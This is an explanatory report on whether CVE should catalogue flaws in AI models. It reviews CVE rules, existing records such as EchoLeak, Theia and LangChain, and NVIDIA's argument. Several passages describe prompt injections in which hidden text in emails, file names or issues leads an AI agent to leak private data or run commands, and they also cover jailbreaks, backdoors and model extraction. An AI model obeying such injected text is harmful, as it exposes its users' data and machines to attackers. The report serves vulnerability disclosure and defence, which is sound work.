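# Objections to using CVE for AI vulnerabilities, and the problem of withheld model weights and training data

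## What does CVE record, and what is an AI system made of?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. Each entry, called a CVE Record, covers one flaw and has a unique identifier, the CVE ID. Software makers, government agencies and company security teams use the IDs to make sure they are talking about the same flaw. The catalogue dates from 1999, and its conventions come from ordinary program code, where a person writes a faulty line, someone can then rewrite it, and users install the new version.

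AI systems contain plenty of ordinary code, but the part that makes them useful is a trained model, a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. People disagree about whether flaws in the model belong in CVE. Objectors argue that these flaws fall outside CVE's definition of a vulnerability, that nobody can count or patch them in the usual way, that they appear only some of the time, and that outsiders cannot document them while the company keeps the numbers and the training data private. Some flaws in AI systems already have CVE Records, so the disagreement is partly about how far to extend an existing practice. Judging it requires knowing fairly exactly what a record contains and which part of an AI system a given flaw is in.

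### A shared name for a flaw

CVE began as a solution to an internal problem at the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit that does technical work for the government. MITRE's security committee wanted to combine results from several vendors' scanners and intrusion detectors in one database, but the products used different names for the same flaw. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) gives the example of a flaw discovered in 1991 that let intruders guess their way into files shared through NFS, the Network File System. One vendor's database listed it as "nfs-guess", another product called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and the CERT Coordination Center, which issues security warnings, had covered it in an advisory about patches for the SunOS operating system. Only someone who read all three descriptions could tell that they concerned the same flaw.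 The number of NFS flaws was also unclear, because one scanner ran 13 checks for them, while one database returned 20 entries and another returned 4.

Linking every pair of databases directly takes n(n − 1)/2 mappings for n databases, or 45 for ten databases. Linking each database to one common list would reduce that to ten. Mann and Christey proposed such a list to serve only as a "logical bridge" between databases. Each entry would contain just a unique name and enough description to distinguish one flaw from another. They doubted that the security community could agree even on how to record the affected operating system, and every extra field would create another possible disagreement.

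They also had to decide how finely to divide flaws, and chose a level more specific than a general type of error, such as a buffer overflow, but less specific than every individual fault in every program. They chose it because existing security tools already worked at roughly that level, so CVE started with a convention for counting flaws but no theory of what a flaw is.

The public CVE list opened in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. In *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures*, Baker, Christey and colleagues (1999) warned readers not to take a CVE name as a sign of severity, and wrote that the descriptions would not give a system administrator enough information to apply patches. CVE names flaws, but the product's maker is responsible for fixing them, and other schemes and people rank them.

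MITRE at first produced the records itself. After 2016 the work spread to outside organisations, and by October 2024 there were 412 of them, according to notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop for partners.

### The life of one record

CVE-2025-32434 is an example of an ordinary flaw in software that AI developers use every day, in this case PyTorch, a free library for building and running neural networks. PyTorch's `torch.load` function reads a saved model file into memory. Such a file can hold more than numbers, and a malicious one can make the computer that opens it run an attacker's commands. PyTorch offered the setting `weights_only=True` as protection, and its documentation described loading with that setting as safe.

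Ji'an Zhou found that a crafted file could still run commands. In OSV's copy of the security advisory, *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), Zhou explains that this mattered because everyone knew the unrestricted mode was dangerous, so careful users had switched to the setting that failed.

A finder requests a CVE ID from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign IDs and publish records within a stated scope. Many CNAs are suppliers, the companies or projects that make the affected products. Others are research groups, national response teams or firms that run bug bounties. If the supplier is not a CNA, MITRE can take the request as the CNA of last resort. The CNA for PyTorch was GitHub, which hosts the project's code.

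According to the official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), GitHub reserved the ID on 8 April 2025 and published the record on 18 April, about half an hour after the advisory appeared. During those ten days the ID had no public content. CNAs reserve IDs so that the people handling a flaw can refer to it while they arrange its disclosure. A reserved ID is later published or rejected.

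Other organisations took up the ID at once and attached their own judgments to it:

- The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment on the day of publication. It recorded no exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate the attack and that success would give them total control.
- GitHub had scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 9.8, as the copy of its data at GCVE (2025) shows. The two scorers answered the comparable questions identically and used different versions of the scoring system.
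- Debian's *CVE-2025-32434* maps the ID to the Linux distribution's own packages. Debian fixed some releases and left the release named bookworm vulnerable, with the note "Minor issue".
- Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434* carries the company's finding that the flaw affects none of its currently supported products.

A flaw can score above 9 in one place and be minor in another without either rating being wrong, because Debian and Red Hat each assess it in their own products. The shared CVE name lets a reader compare their assessments.

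In January 2026 the same finder received credit for another flaw behind the same setting. This flaw could let a crafted file corrupt memory. GCVE's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) links it to a new ID, CVE-2026-24747, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) gives PyTorch 2.10.0 as the version that fixed it. PyTorch 2.6.0 therefore contains the fix for the earlier flaw but not the later one. CVE's main test for giving flaws separate IDs is whether they are independently fixable, meaning that someone can fix one without fixing the other.

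### What a record must contain

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first is "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that an attacker can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system keeps working). The second covers conditions or behaviours that permit "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The PyTorch flaw fits both parts because a crafted file gave an attacker control of the machine through a setting that the documentation had described as safe.

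A CNA should assign an ID when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product falls within the CNA's scope. The record can be short.

| Item | Requirement | In CVE-2025-32434 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected product | Must name at least one, using details such as supplier, product name, versions and dates | PyTorch, versions before 2.6.0 |
| Type or cause | Must state it, preferably with a standard code | CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data |
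| Description | Must include one in English | Three sentences on the product, the flaw and the fix |
| Public reference | Must link to at least one outside source on this specific flaw | GitHub's security advisory |
| Fixed version | Should state it | 2.6.0 |
| Hosted-service tag | Must add it if every listed product exists only as a hosted service | Not applicable |
| Severity score | Optional | 9.3, critical |

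The public reference must exist before the CVE Record or appear along with it, because the record must not be the only place a flaw is first disclosed. The reference must also contain enough information to support what the record states. The requirement to state the cause became slightly looser in August 2026. A CNA that cannot determine the cause at the time of publication may now say so, but must add it once the information exists.

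A CVE record does not have to include attack code, instructions for reproducing the flaw or a fix. When MITRE handles requests itself, it asks for much the same basic information (problem type, supplier, product, version, description and a reference) and treats a severity score as helpful but optional.

Three related schemes are often used alongside CVE. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a list of types of weakness, with codes used to identify a flaw's cause. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password, into a severity rating from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) takes in published CVE records and adds scores, weakness codes and machine-readable product names. It limits these additions to flaws that CISA lists as exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses,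 and flaws in software that meets a federal definition of "critical". Other records contain only the information that the CNA supplied.

### The layers of an AI system

The PyTorch flaw was easy to place because it sat in code with a version number. Other parts of an AI system are less familiar. The CVE Program's 2024 workshop notes list "AI models, systems, and applications" as separate things about which its AI working group had to decide, and record the group asking what it means for a model to have a vulnerability at all. A finer division makes the question easier to handle. Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads and answers email. From the bottom up, it consists of:

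- Training data: the text, images or other examples from which the model learned. For a language model this is usually an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, along with examples of good answers.
- Weights: the numbers learned in training, often many billions of them, which determine how the model turns an input into an output.
- Loading and serving code: ordinary software that reads the weights into memory, passes inputs to the model and returns its outputs. PyTorch belongs here.
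- System prompt and filters: the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of each conversation, and separate checks that block certain inputs or outputs.
- Application: the program around the model. In the email assistant it fetches messages, hands them to the model, and then sends or deletes things according to what comes back.
- Hosted service: the servers, the accounts and the interface through which customers reach everything else.

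A model flaw is unwanted behaviour that comes from the trained model itself and not from the code around it. How closely outsiders can study a flaw depends on how the company releases the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the training data may still be private. A hosted model is available only through the company's service, so outsiders usually have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the weights, training data or internal filters.

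The main attacks on AI systems exploit different layers. An adversarial input exploits the weights. The attacker alters an input, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, until the model makes a mistake. For example, a few stickers on a road sign may make an image classifier misread it. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which small changes will shift the output most, while one without them has to try variations and watch the results.

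A jailbreak also acts on the weights and any filters around them. It is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse, such as one for help with making weapons. The attacker is the user, who might wrap the request in a story or an unusual encoding.

The victim of a prompt injection is normally the user. The flaw lies in the interface between the application and the model. The email assistant combines its user's request and the text of an incoming message into one input, which the model processes as a single sequence. If the message tells the assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model may obey as though the user had asked, and the application then forwards it. The damage depends largely on what the application allows the model to do, so an assistant that can send mail is a much bigger problem than one that can only summarise it.

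In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data, for instance on web pages that a developer is likely to collect. Training on these examples changes the weights and can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger.

Memorisation also starts in the training data, but needs no tampering. The weights retain some passages of the training text closely enough for the model to reproduce them. If those passages include private records or passwords, someone who finds the right input can retrieve them. In model extraction, an attacker sends many requests to a hosted service and uses the answers to train an imitation of the model or, in some cases, to work out part of its weights.

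### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

Much of the recent news about AI and CVE concerns AI tools that find bugs in ordinary software, rather than vulnerabilities in AI systems. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025 in a separate tally. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of what the company was seeing to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck credited 442 of the year's records to Anthropic, whose Glasswing programme is the best-known effort of this kind. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 records of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

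If an AI finds a buffer overflow in a web browser, the bug still has a product, a version and a line of code to change, and CVE handles it as it always has. Whether something is a flaw in an AI system depends on what is broken, regardless of who or what found it, so an AI tool that finds a bug in PyTorch has found a flaw in AI software that is also an ordinary bug. CVE records are little help in identifying which bugs were found by AI, because CVE's rules forbid crediting people or tools in a record's description and the separate field for credits is optional. The flood of bugs found by AI matters for flaws in AI models mainly because the same CNAs would have to find time for both.

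## Which AI flaws already have CVE records?

Most CVE records about AI products describe ordinary bugs like the one in PyTorch. Records of attacks that involve the model itself matter more to the dispute because they show how CNAs have handled such flaws. These records go back to 2019, before large language models were in common use.

### Two fooled filters, one CVE ID

Proofpoint's Email Protection, an email filter sold to companies, wrote details of its spam scoring into message headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. Someone who collected enough of these scores could train an imitation of the scoring model, which is called model extraction, and study it to write emails likely to get past the filter.

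MITRE published *CVE-2019-20634* on 30 March 2020. The description names the product and gives a cut-off date of 8 September 2019, but the separate fields for supplier, product, version and type of weakness contain only "n/a". A program that compares those fields with a list of a company's software would find no match. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists the weakness as CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison", which barely describes the copying of a model.

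In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted that the flaw affected every version of Email Protection, but it offered configuration changes instead of a fixed version. Customers could stop bounce messages containing the scores from being sent for mail to non-existent addresses, or they could remove the scores from the headers. Either change makes the model harder to copy but doesn't change the model itself. Proofpoint also disputed that the attack mattered much, saying that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, that most of its customers ran a second scoring engine, and that the product did not use the copied score directly to block spam. The CVE record includes none of these details, so readers have to follow a link to find them.

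In July 2019, a few months before that record, the research firm Skylight Cyber published an attack on the antivirus product CylancePROTECT, which used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. Adding certain text to a malicious file, without rewriting the malware itself, made the network likely to classify it as harmless. According to CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the attack reportedly worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. CERT/CC considered the difference unimportant because an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

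CERT/CC blamed the model's overreliance on particular details of a file. It considered this an instance of a weakness common to machine learning and expected no easy solution. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, said its engineers added tampering checks to the code that extracts a file's features, strengthened the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company began deploying the patch automatically on 21 July, three days after the disclosure.

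Cylance told CERT/CC that it had fully fixed the flaw. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" still allowed tampering. It advised customers to use other defences as well.

The Cylance antivirus flaw looks like a strong candidate for a CVE Record because it had a named product, a date that separated affected installations from patched ones, a stated cause and a detailed public reference. CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) alerted the public to it as a vulnerability. Yet CERT/CC's note has "None" under CVE IDs and gives no reason. The flaw does have an entry in the separate AI Vulnerability Database, which classes it as an adversarial example (AVID, 2023).

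Severity can't explain why Proofpoint's flaw has a CVE ID and Cylance's doesn't, because Proofpoint's is rated only 3.7 out of 10, while CERT/CC thought that even unsophisticated attackers could exploit Cylance's. Perhaps somebody requested an ID for Proofpoint's flaw and nobody requested one for Cylance's. The Cylance case counts against the claim that model flaws never have an identifiable product or a fix, but it supports the worry that fixes are incomplete.

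### Prompt injection in libraries and applications

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications around language models. Its LLMMathChain component answered math questions by having the model write a short Python program and then running it. An attacker who could influence the question could get the model to write code that did something other than arithmetic, and LangChain would run it.

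MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) attributes the flaw to this component, in versions up to 0.0.131. That seems right. Either a model that never wrote harmful code or a library that didn't run unchecked code would have prevented the attack, but the library's developers could change only the library. MITRE again entered "n/a" for the product and gave no fixed version. The record links to a code change, two GitHub discussions and an image posted on Twitter. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), a copy of the NVD entry, labels the code change as a patch. The record has no information on which models the attack worked against, or how reliably.

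GitLab hosts software projects and lets teams discuss their work in "issues", some of them private. In February 2025 it published CVE-2024-3303, for a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. Prompt injection already had its own weakness code by then, CWE-1427. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, from CIRCL, Luxembourg's centre for responding to security incidents, reproduces the full record, which lists three ranges of affected versions and gives 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as the versions to upgrade to.

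The record's version data are as good as those for any ordinary bug, so a customer can tell exactly what to install. But its description of the flaw omits the AI feature involved, the model behind that feature and how the attacker's text reached it. The record's two links lead to GitLab's internal discussion and the finder's bug-bounty report, and both require permission to open.

CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", attributes the weakness to the way a product builds its prompts, which leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists remedies that include training the model to disregard malicious inputs, fine-tuning it, and repeating the tests whenever its weights change. A CNA that uses this code therefore places the fault in the application's prompt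 construction, even where the best available remedy might be a better-trained model.

### EchoLeak and the one-sentence record

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a hosted assistant that can search a user's email and files. The security firm Aim Labs discovered EchoLeak, a prompt injection that arrived in an email. When the user later asked Copilot a question, the hidden instructions could make it put private data into its answer in a form that sent the data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how the attack got past a filter for prompt injections and then separate controls on links and images. Some of those controls were ordinary web security, so the attack depended on more than the model following the hidden instructions.

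Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The record, CVE-2025-32711, appeared on 11 June, after the fix.

The one-sentence description of CVE-2025-32711 attributes the flaw to "AI command injection" in Copilot and gives the result as disclosure of information over a network. The copy at GCVE (2025) has the hosted-service tag and a dash in place of the affected version. It doesn't include which filters failed or what Microsoft changed. The listed weakness type has also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy kept by Spain's cybersecurity agency, has CWE-77, for command injection, while the current record has the broader CWE-74, and neither is the code for prompt injection.

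STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) reproduces the record for a different flaw from a year later, CVE-2026-26133, whose description matches EchoLeak's word for word apart from a capital letter. The scoring data differ, since Microsoft judged that the newer flaw required some action by the user and rated it 7.1, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak. A CVE description should distinguish one flaw from another, but these are too brief to do so. Someone who hears about a Copilot data leak and doesn't know its ID would have to work out which record applies from the dates and scores.

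### A coding agent in 2026

AI coding agents read a lot of text written by strangers because they work in other people's projects. Eclipse Theia, an open-source platform for building code editors, includes an AI chat agent. Versions before 1.71.0 put the names of a project's files and folders into the agent's prompt without separating them from its system instructions. An attacker could publish a project with instructions hidden in those names. If a developer opened the project and asked the agent to analyse it, the agent might follow those instructions, and the attacker could then use other features to leak data or run commands on the developer's machine.

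The Eclipse Foundation published this flaw as CVE-2026-44688 on 18 June 2026, and blamed the way Theia assembled the prompt. The description is much fuller than Microsoft's and explains each step, but it omits which model the agent used, how often the attack worked and what changed in version 1.71.0.

Four minutes later Eclipse published a companion record, CVE-2026-46580, with the same finder and fixed version. In this flaw, Theia automatically loaded certain files from a project as replacements for the agent's system prompt. Theia thus delivered a stranger's text to the model as its developer's instructions, so even a model that could perfectly separate the two would have followed it. Eclipse gave both flaws the code CWE-1427, along with another for including functionality from an untrusted source.

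Other CNAs use CWE-1427 just as loosely. One record covers a small calculator service that ran mathematical expressions as program code without checking them, which would be dangerous even without a language model. Amazon used it for a tool that let an attacker bypass its request for human approval. CWE-1427 therefore does not reliably identify flaws in models. It also misses many prompt injections. LangChain's and EchoLeak's records, for example, have CWE-74 instead.

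Put together, the fields of the five records look like this:

| Record | Affected versions | Weakness code | Severity | Fix in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-20634, Proofpoint | "n/a"; date in description | CWE-697, from NVD | 3.7 | None |
| CVE-2023-29374, LangChain | "n/a"; version in description | CWE-74, from CISA | 9.8, from CISA | Link to a code change |
| CVE-2024-3303, GitLab | Three version ranges | CWE-1427 | 6.4 | Three fixed versions |
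| CVE-2025-32711, Copilot | "-" | CWE-74 | 9.3, or 7.5 from NVD | Link to Microsoft's advisory |
| CVE-2026-44688, Theia | Before 1.71.0 | CWE-1427 and CWE-829 | 8.4 | Implied: 1.71.0 |

The best version data come from GitLab and Eclipse, which were describing their own downloadable software. MITRE, rather than the companies concerned, wrote the two records with "n/a". Microsoft knew its own product, but Copilot had no version that a customer could look up. The quality of these fields seems to depend much more on who wrote the record and how the product reached its users than on how deeply the model was involved.

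### How many records concern AI?

The most direct attempt to answer this is by Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, who examined about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. Nobody could read that many by hand, so Maugeri built a system of several AI agents on an "actor-critic" pattern, in which one agent proposes a label and another criticises the proposal. The system sorted records into three categories:

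- Non-AI, for everything unrelated to AI.
- AI Supply Chain, for traditional flaws in the software on which AI systems depend.
- Adversarial AI, for flaws that involve attacks on AI itself. The system then matched these to the types of attack in a 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency.

It labelled about 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. Supply-chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records (about 1,340) and adversarial ones 0.52% (about 670). Maugeri found that disclosures with adversarial implications had increased since 2024, but that some of NIST's categories remained underrepresented.

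The method's built-in accuracy check is the critic agent, which is also an AI system and could share the first agent's mistakes. The study's abstract gives no error rate, and even a low one would matter with categories this small. If the system wrongly labelled one in 400 unrelated records as adversarial, it would produce about 320 false entries, nearly half of that category. The finding that supply-chain flaws outnumber adversarial ones could hold despite a fair amount of error, but the 0.52% figure is much less reliable.

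Maugeri concluded that CVE's current disclosure practices capture the adversarial side of AI poorly, and called for more detailed write-ups. Maugeri also recommended that future classifiers use material outside the records, such as the full text of advisories. A classifier that saw only EchoLeak's one-sentence description, for example, would have very little information.

A smaller study, *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025), found a broadly similar mix of flaws. It covers 529 CVE Records for software around large language models and classes 431 of them (81.5%) as traditional. It labels the other 98 "LLM-specific", but most are less exotic than that suggests. More than half concern the careless handling of model files, prompt templates and datasets, and 28 are unsafe loading of model files, the same type of flaw as PyTorch's. Many of these would presumably count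 as supply-chain flaws under Maugeri's scheme.

Newer counts are larger. The security company Trend Micro's report *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts 2,130 AI-related CVE Records in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024. According to Black Kite's *The AI Factor*, that total was 4.42% of all records published in 2025. Trend Micro's count for one year exceeds Maugeri's for almost five. AI software grew quickly, but that growth can't explain most of the gap, because Trend Micro's figures imply about 1,600 records for 2024, which Maugeri's study also covered.

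Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) searched only for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, and found four records for 2024, all of them prompt injections. The broader count for the same year is about 400 times higher, and the definition of "AI-related" must account for much of the difference. Anyone who cites a total as evidence that CVE already handles AI flaws, or that it barely does, needs to specify which flaws they mean.

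### Does any record list a model's weights?

None of the records described here lists model weights as the affected product. By mid-October 2026, GCVE listed 19 records with CWE-1427. The ten with 2026 IDs cover products such as GitLab, Microsoft's Edge browser, Theia and a home media manager. Five older records with the same code, listed by CIRCL, cover GitLab, the code editor Windsurf and tools from Salesforce. All fifteen name an application, a library or a tool. There may be an exception among the several thousand AI-related records, but it would be unusual.

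Some records include details about the model. The Windsurf record, for example, specifies that the attack worked in the editor's "Write mode using SWE-1 model", which is more than most records disclose. But its product field lists only Windsurf, version 1.10.7, so a reader can't tell whether the flaw would remain if the editor used another model.

A 2026 CVE record describes a flaw in nnU-Net, a framework for analysing images. The project used a Claude agent to sort incoming GitHub issues, and any logged-in user could open an issue whose text went straight into the agent's prompt. The record names the Claude tool but assigns the flaw to nnU-Net, because the project's own configuration file let strangers reach an agent that could run commands. nnU-Net fixed the flaw in version 2.4.1.

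A flaw can also put the weights themselves at risk. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-40979* (2026) describes a flaw in Spring AI, a library for adding AI features to Java applications, that could expose an application's model file to others in a shared environment. Here too the affected product is the library, and the fix is a newer version of it. The *Security Advisory* list kept by HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, includes a similar case in which a crafted model file could run an attacker's code. The firm attributed that flaw to Keras, the library that loads the file.

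In each record from LangChain onward where the fix is known, the fix changed code or configuration around the model. Such fixes are possible even when an attack works through the model, though they may be harder. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested 20 combinations of AI agent and model on repairing two groups of software flaws: 41 that attackers exploited through a language model's behaviour, and 75 from the same software ecosystem that they did not exploit this way. The flaws exploited through a model's behaviour were consistently harder and more expensive to repair.

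The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that CVE IDs generally belong to applications and frameworks rather than models. The existing records are consistent with that view, but they support it less strongly than they seem to because of how they are created.

Many of these records come from suppliers acting as CNAs for their own products. When GitLab finds a prompt injection in its own product, it can publish a record and offer customers a fix. A record that blamed another company's model would normally fall outside GitLab's scope and give those customers nothing to install. The wording of CWE-1427 also favors naming the application. These records would therefore list applications even if half of all prompt injections were better understood as model failures.

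Counts based on CVE records also miss flaws that never received an ID. HiddenLayer's list includes such security issues in AI projects, and the Cylance bypass is another example, even though the supplier changed its model. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Ben Edwards of the security company Empirical Security pointed out that findings become records only after human review and coordination. That process is easier for a bug with a clear owner and a code change than for a model behaviour that its developer may not consider a vulnerability.

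## Does a flaw in a model meet CVE's definition of a vulnerability?

NVIDIA's 2025 blog post *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* is the fullest defence of assigning CVE IDs to applications and frameworks instead of models.

### NVIDIA's argument

NVIDIA describes a model as a mathematical system stored in a static file. The file does nothing until a framework loads it and an application sends it inputs, and NVIDIA places the vulnerabilities in that surrounding code. It sorts most proposals for model CVEs into three categories:

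- Flaws in the application or framework, such as insecure handling of user sessions. These can have CVE IDs, but the IDs belong to that software.
- Supply-chain problems, such as tampered weights, poisoned datasets or compromised repositories. NVIDIA would mostly leave these to supply-chain security, which checks where files came from and whether anyone has altered them.
- Statistical behaviours, such as memorisation, bias and susceptibility to adversarial inputs. NVIDIA considers these inherent in models and outside CVE's definition, and expects application designers to deal with them.

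It then offers two questions for testing any proposed CVE for a model. Did the model fail at its "intended inference function" (turning an input into an output), and did that failure breach a security property? Is the problem specific enough to this model that a CVE ID would help users identify and remedy it? NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases. Anyone with unrestricted access to any model can try to copy it, probe its training data or fool it, so an ID for one model would only describe a problem that all models share.

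NVIDIA goes through the main attacks one by one:

| Attack | Cause, according to NVIDIA | Where NVIDIA places the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model or extracting weights | Unrestricted queries, or outputs that include too much detail | Application or service |
| Recovering training data | Crafted inputs that exploit overfitting and the model's confidence | System around the model |
| Adversarial inputs and jailbreaks | The model applies its parameters as trained | Application that fails to detect or limit such inputs |
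| Malicious code in a model file | Unsafe file format or loader | Framework |
| Poisoned training data | Tampering during training | Sometimes the model itself |

The argument relies on NVIDIA's view that attacks on models follow the same pattern as blind SQL injection, an attack on applications that store their data in an SQL database. A vulnerable application inserts a visitor's text directly into its database query. An attacker uses that text to ask the database yes-or-no questions, and works out secret data one bit at a time from how the application responds. The database answers every query correctly, so the flaw is considered to be in the application, which should never have let a stranger write its queries.

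The comparison is pretty good for prompt injections like the one in LangChain's math component. Cases where the unwanted output is itself the harm are harder.

### Working as designed

NVIDIA's case depends heavily on the idea that a model under attack is performing normal inference. Every output is normal inference in the sense that it results from applying the weights to an input, but by that standard a model could never fail. Even a backdoored model applies its weights as trained, which is why the hidden trigger works. Yet NVIDIA accepts that a deliberately backdoored model may warrant a CVE ID, so it must sometimes judge a model by what somebody intended it to do.

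PyTorch's loading function, which is ordinary software, also ran its code exactly as written. It was vulnerable because it did not behave as the documentation said it would.

The CVE Program's current rules also recognise vulnerabilities in technology that works as designed. CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially where the resulting behaviour is surprising or poorly documented. They may also treat an old design as newly vulnerable when circumstances change. The rules' examples are cryptographic algorithms that faster computers have made insecure, and protocols designed to send data as plain text, which people once found acceptable.

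NVIDIA also shortens CVE's definition, saying that a vulnerability must violate a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. CVE's full wording doesn't mention guarantees, and a negative impact on any of the three is enough. The definition also covers behaviour that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. NVIDIA's post doesn't discuss this second part, which fits a misbehaving model better than the first.

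The part of the definition after the semicolon could be read as another way to meet the definition, or as a more general restatement of the part before it. Either way, a CNA has to consider what policy the behaviour violates.

### A jailbreak and a leaked email

Two hypothetical cases illustrate how NVIDIA's questions apply. In the first, a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, but gives the instructions when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. In the second, a company has trained a model on its customers' emails. A stranger types the opening words of one email, and the model completes it with the customer's address and account number.

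Neither model has failed if the inference function is only meant to calculate an output, but both have if it is meant to do what the developer wanted. The developer trained the chatbot to refuse such requests, and presumably did not want the other model to reproduce private mail.

The leaked email clearly violates a security property, confidentiality. The jailbreak exposes nobody's data, alters nothing and leaves the service running. Any harm comes later and elsewhere, if someone uses the instructions. So the jailbreak probably does fail NVIDIA's first test, but because it violates no security property, which is a better reason than "normal inference".

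On the second question, NVIDIA is right that leakage of training data is a general problem in machine learning. Buffer overflows are a general problem in programs written in C, too, and CVE still gives IDs to individual ones, while CWE names the type. Which emails a model can leak depends on that model's training data and weights. Another business using the same model would want to know about it. The jailbreak may well work on several companies' models, in which case an ID for only one of them would be less informative. (CVE has separate rules on counting shared flaws.)

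The comparison with SQL injection is also weaker in the case of the leaked email. A database stores records on purpose and lets developers control who can read them, so a developer who ignores those controls is at fault. Someone who builds an application on another company's model usually doesn't know which passages the model has memorized, and can't easily filter them out.

NVIDIA recommends applying query monitoring or differential privacy "at the system level". Monitoring can be part of the application, but differential privacy usually requires the company that trains the model to add measured amounts of random noise during training, so that no single example has much effect on the weights. If "the system" includes training, NVIDIA has conceded a good deal, because the remedy changes the model.

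MITRE's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, supports both sides. The copy in CVE Find's *Détail du CWE-1427* contrasts output that the model's designer would not have wanted, such as racial slurs, with output that goes to a code interpreter and lets an attacker run commands. How far an attacker can alter data depends on how the application uses the model, which supports NVIDIA's position. But under confidentiality, the entry warns that an attacker might extract sensitive information from the model. Another copy, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, advises that jailbreaking may have a different root cause and need a different code.

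NVIDIA has a stake in this question, which is a reason to check its argument carefully. It releases AI models, and under its proposal a jailbreak or a memorised passage in one of them would not normally lead to a CVE Record against that model. But its interests do not all favour the proposal, because it also makes software for running models, and flaws in that software would still qualify for CVE Records. *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller's post for the security company Zafran, mentions that bugs in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server received ordinary CVE Records and patches.

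*Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, also places poisoning and evasion attacks on models outside CVE's scope, but concludes that the arrangements for sharing vulnerability information need to change to accommodate them.

### When is a refusal a security policy?

Under rule 4.1.2, CNAs should not treat a behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. The CVE Program's examples of security impact are an increase in an attacker's access, a decrease in availability, "or another violation of security policy". A violation of security policy is therefore a security impact in its own right, so the jailbreak's status depends on whether the chatbot's refusal enforces a *security* policy.

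A flaw in a model often doesn't meet CVE's definition of a vulnerability. A developer who trains a chatbot not to write insults is deciding what sort of product to sell, and a user who gets an insult out of it has not broken into anything. But suppose a company lets only verified customers use its model to search for weaknesses in computer networks, and trains the model to refuse everyone else. A jailbreak that gives an unverified user the same help increases that person's access in a fairly literal sense. The two products might use identical training and filters. Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability under CVE's definition probably depends on what the refusal is for.

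OpenAI, a CNA for its own products, avoids these case-by-case decisions by excluding all "AI model safety vulnerabilities" from its assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025). These include jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which the company asks people to report through other channels. The policy covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, data or distributed software.

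The wording of this exclusion is slightly awkward, since a "policy bypass" sounds a lot like the second half of CVE's definition. OpenAI presumably means its safety and content policies, not its security policies. That distinction works for the weapon instructions, but less well for a jailbreak that exposes another user's data, which seems to belong in both the excluded category and the one OpenAI covers.

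Developers also rarely publish a precise list of what their models will refuse. CVE's AI Working Group raised this problem at the October 2024 workshop. According to the CVE Program's notes, providers of language models "are not specific about what they will not generate", and a model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy "could warrant a CVE assignment".

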